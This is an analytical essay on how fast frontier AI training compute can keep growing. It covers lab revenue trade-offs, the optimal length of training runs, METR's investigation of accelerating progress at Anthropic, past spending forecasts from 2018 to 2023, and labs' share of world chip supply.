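When chips are scarce, a laboratory that trains a model gives up the revenue it could have earned by using those chips to serve more customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving. According to Tom's Hardware, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is about $4.50 for every dollar spent on serving. These are averages, and the next customer might bring in less, but demand exceeded capacity, so Anthropic probably gave up substantial revenue to keep two thirds of its compute for research.

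Customers also finance later training. According to growth rates reported by Hindustan Times, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which more revenue pays for more compute. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so new revenue takes time to add compute. A surge in use can therefore leave less compute for training in one year and pay for much more the next.

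Anthropic's accounts so far show little sign of customer use crowding out research. Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. Part of the reason is that Anthropic made its models cheaper to serve and limited how much customers could use them at peak hours, which left some demand unmet.

### When a longer run stops being worthwhile

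Longer runs supplied about a third of past growth in training compute, but there is a limit to how long a run is worth making. A laboratory that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start earlier to get more training time, but this commits it to older chips and methods. Beyond a certain run length, it gets a better model by waiting and starting with improved ones.

Let L be the length of the run in years and g the combined rate at which chips and methods improve, expressed as a continuous rate. A run that ends on a fixed date must start L years before it, when chips and methods were worse by a factor of e^(−gL). Its effective compute, which counts a better method as if it were extra FLOP, is then proportional to

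L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year. The combined improvement is 4.05× a year, or a continuous rate of g = 1.40, so the best length L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the two rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

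By the same formula, effective compute falls only slightly on either side of the 8.6-month limit. Runs of six months and of a year both yield about 94 per cent of the maximum. The year-long run occupies the chips for twice as long for the same result, so a laboratory with other uses for its chips has good reason to stop well before 8.6 months. But it would lose little by letting a run continue somewhat longer, for instance because a new cluster was late. The seven months that would keep a run at Meta's Hyperion site on the 5× trend are comfortably within this range.

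Training time for the five largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. If that trend continues, it will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029, so some laboratories may already have reached it.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how much more slowly training compute would have grown without longer runs. It compares actual compute with what the same hardware would have supplied in a run of exactly one year. Actual compute grew 4.8× a year. With run length fixed, it would have grown 3.2× a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.3× to 4.3×. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about two years instead of a year and a half. The 3.2× estimate is based on only 19 models, but dividing 4.8 by the 1.4× annual growth in run length gives a similar 3.4×.

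This older analysis sets the limit at a full year and projects that runs will reach it around 2029. Epoch AI gives two different intervals for that date, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030, so its uncertainty is unclear. The limit of about nine months comes from an explicit calculation and is the better guide to when growth could slow.

A laboratory can make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster, at one site or several, but this requires new hardware, whereas a longer run does not.

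### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best length for a run gets shorter when methods improve faster. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, from 3× to 9× a year, the same formula would give 4.8 months. A November 2026 report suggests that progress at Anthropic may have sped up by about that much, although it measured test scores rather than algorithms alone.

METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, had four researchers investigate Anthropic for 11 weeks. They looked at models' scores on an index that combines many tests of ability, including those of Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Globaia, the scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

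METR wrote that it was confident the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Its best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own models in research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) both quote METR's sentence about training compute. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

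The finding doesn't mean that compute stopped mattering. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic was using more of it. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, steady exponential growth in compute produces a steady rise in scores. Doubling the rate at which scores rise would require compute to grow much faster. If compute were the only source of progress and had been growing 5× a year, it would have had to start growing 25× a year.

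Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

A rival interpretation is that one unusually large training run caused a single jump in the scores, in which case the true speed-up would be only 1.2× to 1.5×. METR's statement about training compute contradicts this, and it deserves more weight than guesses from public scores because METR saw internal compute figures that its critics did not. The size of the speed-up is less certain, since the estimate falls to 1.4× when METR adds other laboratories' models to the trend.

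METR also saw no significant bottleneck in compute for training or experiments over the next 12 months. This is compatible with Anthropic's shortage of capacity for customers, because a company that reserves most of its chips for research can have enough for that work but too few for customers. However, METR's researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and say they may have missed some.

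### Runs delayed for safety and security

Laboratories also postponed training in 2026 for reasons other than money or chip supply. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August for safety reasons. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

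During such a delay, a laboratory can use its chips for customers or for experiments it considers safe, but the large run appears later in the data. Dario Amodei later called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If the laboratories acted on that call, their largest runs could fall below the 5× trend even as they kept buying chips.

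## How long spending can grow faster than hardware improves

Even if no laboratory slows down voluntarily, spending can't outgrow hardware for ever, because at some point nobody can pay for the next run. Several forecasters have tried to date that point. They needed the present cost of the largest run, the factor by which it grows each year, and the most that anyone would pay:

years until the limit = log(limit ÷ present cost) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

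For example, a cost of $1 billion that triples every year reaches a limit of $100 billion after 4.2 years. Raising the limit to $200 billion adds less than eight months, while slowing the growth to 1.5× a year adds about seven years. The forecasts therefore depend much more on the growth rate than on the limit.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2023

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed part of this growth to custom chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. OpenAI therefore thought the trend could continue for several more years.

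*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) separated the effect of cheaper hardware from that of higher spending and calculated how long spending could keep growing. The cost of a FLOP was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so spending had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years to sustain the trend in training compute. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, had cost about $10 million, including experiments. A private company might spend up to $20 billion on one project, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The American government might spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, and would reach that limit in five to six years. Chips a thousand times cheaper would have added only three or four years.

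Growth slowed long before spending reached either limit. AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by Carey's figures. GPT-3 took only twice as much two and a half years later, when the trend implied more than 500 times as much. This is consistent with Carey's dates, which he had called upper bounds, but not with OpenAI's forecast. Greg Brockman had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years. Chips improved within the range Carey assumed, so the trend ended because budgets stopped growing so fast. Perhaps nobody had yet shown that a much larger model would be worth the money.

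Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of GDP. She also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that this amount would double every 2.5 years.

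Her numbers for 2025 imply a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. They are close because two errors largely cancelled out. Grok 4's run cost about half of what she assumed, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, also rates her as close on both factors. It finds a much larger error in her forecast for algorithms, which she expected to improve by 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200 per cent.

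Her path after 2025 looks much too slow so far. If spending grows 1.4× a year and FLOP per dollar 1.3×, compute grows only 1.9× a year, and spending reaches 1 per cent of GDP in the early 2040s.

Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected even slower growth. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their median forecasts from a 2022 tournament with Cotra's assumptions. The superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million at the end of 2024 and the cost to double every 8.4 years. On that path, no run would have cost as much as Grok 4's until about 2057.

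In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) showed that hardware progress could do little to sustain the 3.4-month doubling in training compute. If the doubling continued and compute prices stayed constant, one training run would cost more than America's GDP by June 2026. That date would move to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

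The CSET report projected that chip supply would become a limit even earlier. It estimated that data centres received about 35 million accelerators a year and used each for three years. By December 2025, a training run that kept to the trend would have occupied all of them for three years. Such a run would have used about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 3,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. A tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved the date by only a year.

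Lohn and Musser were right that this trend could not last, and they suspected that it had already ended. They expected progress to come from efficiency rather than massive increases in compute, but compute then kept growing about fivefold a year. They called $2 billion "a very high sticker price" for a training run, but one that a country could afford. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent nearly five times that amount on compute.

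Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) projected spending from the estimated training costs of 124 systems. Costs had grown 3.1× a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) across all the systems, but only 1.6× a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) across the 25 that were unusually large for their time. Cottier used the slower rate for his best guess, in which the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $380 million in 2025 to $233 billion, 1 per cent of America's 2021 GDP, in 2040, with a 90 per cent interval of 2033 to 2062.

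Cottier's cost estimate for 2025 was very good, considering that the most expensive run in his data had cost about $3 million. His estimate of the growth rate was less accurate. As he pointed out, AlphaGo Zero and its relatives were so expensive for their time that they flattened the trend for large systems. Before he took other people's views into account, he had estimated a cost of $200 million and growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The revision made his cost estimate more accurate but his growth estimate less accurate.

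The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of what happened. The rows for Carey and for Lohn and Musser give the growth needed to sustain the old trend, which none of them expected to last.

| Forecast | Largest run in 2025 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | | 5–8× | 1.2–1.8× |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 1.4× | 1.3× |
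| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | | 8–12× | 1.0–1.4× |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| Cottier, 2023 | $380 million | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Estimates of what happened | $490 million | 3.5× | 1.4× |

The growth rates that Cotra, the superforecasters and Cottier assume apply from about 2025, whereas the last row covers the years since 2020, so spending could still slow to their rates. Still, the hardware assumptions are all fairly accurate, while the spending assumptions differ by a factor of ten. Spending can change more abruptly than hardware because a few executives can triple a budget in one year, while chips improve through a long series of engineering steps.

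If costs keep growing 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $490 million, they will reach Cottier's $233 billion in mid-2030, or in mid-2032 at the older estimate of 2.4× a year. Both dates are probably too early, because these are amortized costs and somebody has to buy the hardware first. A nine-month run uses up about 24 per cent of its hardware's value, so a run with an amortized cost of $233 billion would need nearly $1 trillion of equipment.

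*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the purchase cost instead. If past trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. A nine-month run on that system would have an amortized cost of about $48 billion, a fifth of Cottier's limit. The cost of a run has grown faster than the cost of the machines partly because runs became longer, and they have little room to get longer still.

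### How much of the world's compute the laboratories already use

A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while its share of that supply rises. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a May 2026 Epoch AI article by Josh You, estimates how much further that share can rise. He calls the figures more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data.

OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures correspond to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to an estimate by You based on the specifications of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion in 2025 gives a similar result at plausible rental prices.

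Anthropic's total capacity is less certain. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70 per cent of OpenAI's, although Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. The estimate here is at least 1 million H100-equivalents, with about half of that capacity coming from Amazon chips on a single campus in Indiana.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Of these, 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. You's best guess is that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the capacity in use. Even including xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably below half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and programs for images or biology.

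OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. You uses these rates for a simple illustration. If two laboratories start with 20 per cent of the total and grow 33 per cent faster than the total each year, their share after t years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent just before the end of the fifth year. It cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot keep growing at this rate for more than 5.6 years.

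More recent data imply a shorter schedule. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year, and the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. If laboratories still quadruple their compute each year, their share of the total would then grow by 60 per cent a year. If that share starts at 20 per cent at the end of 2025, it would reach 80 per cent in late 2028.

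A laboratory's compute is the world's compute multiplied by the laboratory's share, so its growth factor is the growth factor of the world's compute multiplied by that of the share. Once the share stops rising, the laboratory's compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry increases the world's total. The share would stop rising well before it reached 100 per cent. Other companies hold long contracts for many of the chips, and Google and Meta use chips for recommendation systems that earn them a great deal, so each further percentage point is likely to cost more than the last.

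The room for growth is also somewhat smaller than the headline suggests, because You's totals leave out the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon use to serve the two laboratories' models to their own customers. Including those chips would add roughly a quarter to each laboratory's compute.

### The cost of growing fourfold a year

If the laboratories had most of the chips and still wanted four times as much compute every year, the whole industry's output would have to quadruple. With performance per dollar rising 1.49× a year, the fastest of the usual estimates, spending would have to grow by

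4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7× a year

According to You, $1 trillion in 2027 is a plausible starting point for the world's spending on AI chips and data centres. The table compares compute growth of 4× a year with the recent rate of 2.5×, which requires spending to grow about 1.7× a year. It assumes world output stays at $110 trillion.

| Year | Spending for 4× growth | Share of world output | Spending for 2.5× growth | Share of world output |
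|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 1% | $1.0 trillion | 1% |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 2% | $1.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | 7% | $2.8 trillion | 3% |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | 18% | $4.7 trillion | 4% |
| 2031 | $52 trillion | 47% | $7.9 trillion | 7% |
| 2032 | $140 trillion | 127% | $13 trillion | 12% |

By 2030, fourfold growth would cost more than half of America's output of about $33 trillion, and by 2032 it would cost more than the whole world produces. The starting point of $1 trillion in 2027 may be too low, because the five largest hyperscalers' capex already came to $920 billion a year at the third-quarter rate of 2026. But starting from $1.5 trillion would bring every date in the 4× columns forward by only five months.

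The industry's spending has already passed that of the historical projects forecasters used as limits. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of America's GDP in its peak year, equivalent to $122 billion today, and NASA's budget at Apollo's peak at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimate that America's largest technology companies will spend $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of GDP.

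The comparison is loose, because those companies also build abroad and expect a profit. Government programmes had to compete for tax money, whereas investors may pay for AI as long as they expect revenue to follow. So 1 per cent of GDP is a poor guess for the limit on the whole industry, but there is still a limit. Fourfold growth would require spending 7 per cent of world output by 2029, and that would take workers, factories and electricity that other industries now use.

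### What flat spending would still buy

Compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. Suppose each year's new chips have supplied 2.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's, and spending then stays flat while performance per dollar still rises 1.49-fold a year. If nobody retires old chips, the world's stock of compute grows 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending and 1.7-fold in the second, after which annual growth gradually slows towards 1.49-fold.

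After five years the stock would be about 13 times as large, and a laboratory that also doubled its share would have about 25 times its original compute. With continued growth of 2.5× a year, the stock would be almost 100 times as large. Companies can also keep training new models on the chips they have while better ones arrive, so You sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

But the largest training runs would grow far more slowly than they have since 2020. At 1.49× a year, a tenfold increase takes 5.8 years, compared with 17 months at 5×. If performance per dollar improves by only 30 per cent a year, the same increase takes almost nine years.

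### Economic growth, cheaper chips and better algorithms

AI could raise the ceiling on spending by making the economy grow faster. Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, simulates how investment in AI rises as the technology becomes more capable. Davidson estimates that going from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In his median simulation, this transition takes three years.

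That speed no longer requires a large acceleration. *Takeoff speeds update* reports that effective compute has grown about 12× a year, compared with about 2.5× in Davidson's original model. At 12× a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.7 years. Full automation could then arrive around when the money runs out, if AI is already near the 20 per cent threshold.

But faster economic growth would delay the ceiling only a little. If spending grows 2.7× a year and world output grows 3 per cent, spending rises from 1 to 10 per cent of output in 2.4 years. If output grows 30 per cent a year, it takes 3.2 years, about nine months longer. Carey similarly wrote in 2018 that a trend as fast as OpenAI's could last much beyond a decade only if output grew at least tenfold a year.

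Economic growth would help more if AI also made hardware improve faster. If spending keeps rising 70 per cent a year, compute can grow fourfold a year only if performance per dollar rises about 2.35× a year, well above even the 1.49× of recent years. AI might help engineers design chips at that pace, but new designs still need factories, which take years to build.

Cheaper custom chips offer a smaller and more certain gain. If competition from Google's and Amazon's chips eliminated Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, each dollar would buy four times as many chips, equal to one year of fourfold growth. Cutting the margin to 50 per cent would provide six months of growth. The real effect would be smaller, because buildings, networks and electricity would cost the same, and memory makers could raise their prices.

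Better algorithms could make the ceiling on training compute less important, though they don't raise it. Astral Codex Ten cites Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve about 3× a year. Training compute now grows 5× a year, so effective compute grows about 15×. If hardware alone drove compute growth, at 1.49× a year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5× a year, which is a little more than half as fast as now on a logarithmic scale.

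This assumes that researchers could find better algorithms just as quickly with less compute, but algorithmic progress could also slow if they had fewer chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger models and more training accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. However, METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute.

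Many customers may not need the largest models. Philipp Schmid of the AI company Hugging Face argued in Fortune (2024) that a small model trained for one task, such as turning a plain English request into a database query, could outperform GPT-4. If enough customers choose small models, laboratories will earn less from the largest ones, and investors may stop paying for them before any physical or economic limit applies.

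### Will growth slow in 2027?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. The spending ceiling does not require a slowdown that early. Forecasters have also predicted the end of this growth before. In March 2024, for example, the Washington think tank CNAS called the growth in training compute unsustainable, when the cost of the largest runs was doubling every ten months.

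The strongest argument against a slowdown in 2027 is that companies decided on much of that year's compute in 2025, because large sites take about two years to build. The laboratories could also still take a larger share of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock grows 2.5×, they will use between 38 and 51 per cent of that stock at the end of 2027.

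OpenAI's plans are consistent with its compute growing only slightly more slowly than before. According to You, the company's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5× a year since 2025. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has recently improved by 43 per cent a year, and at that rate OpenAI's total compute would grow about 3.6× a year. A sharp slowdown would require cancelled orders, another delay in chip production or a deliberate pause.

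Ord's expectation is easier to defend for the largest training runs. If runs stop getting longer in 2027, the 5× trend falls to about 3.6× a year. Computing power at the largest single site is planned to grow only 2.2× a year, which would slow the trend further unless laboratories connect several sites. Growth in the largest runs could therefore slow appreciably in 2027 while total spending keeps rising. The spending limit would begin to matter around 2029, when the two laboratories might use most of the world's AI chips and another fourfold increase would cost about $7 trillion a year.
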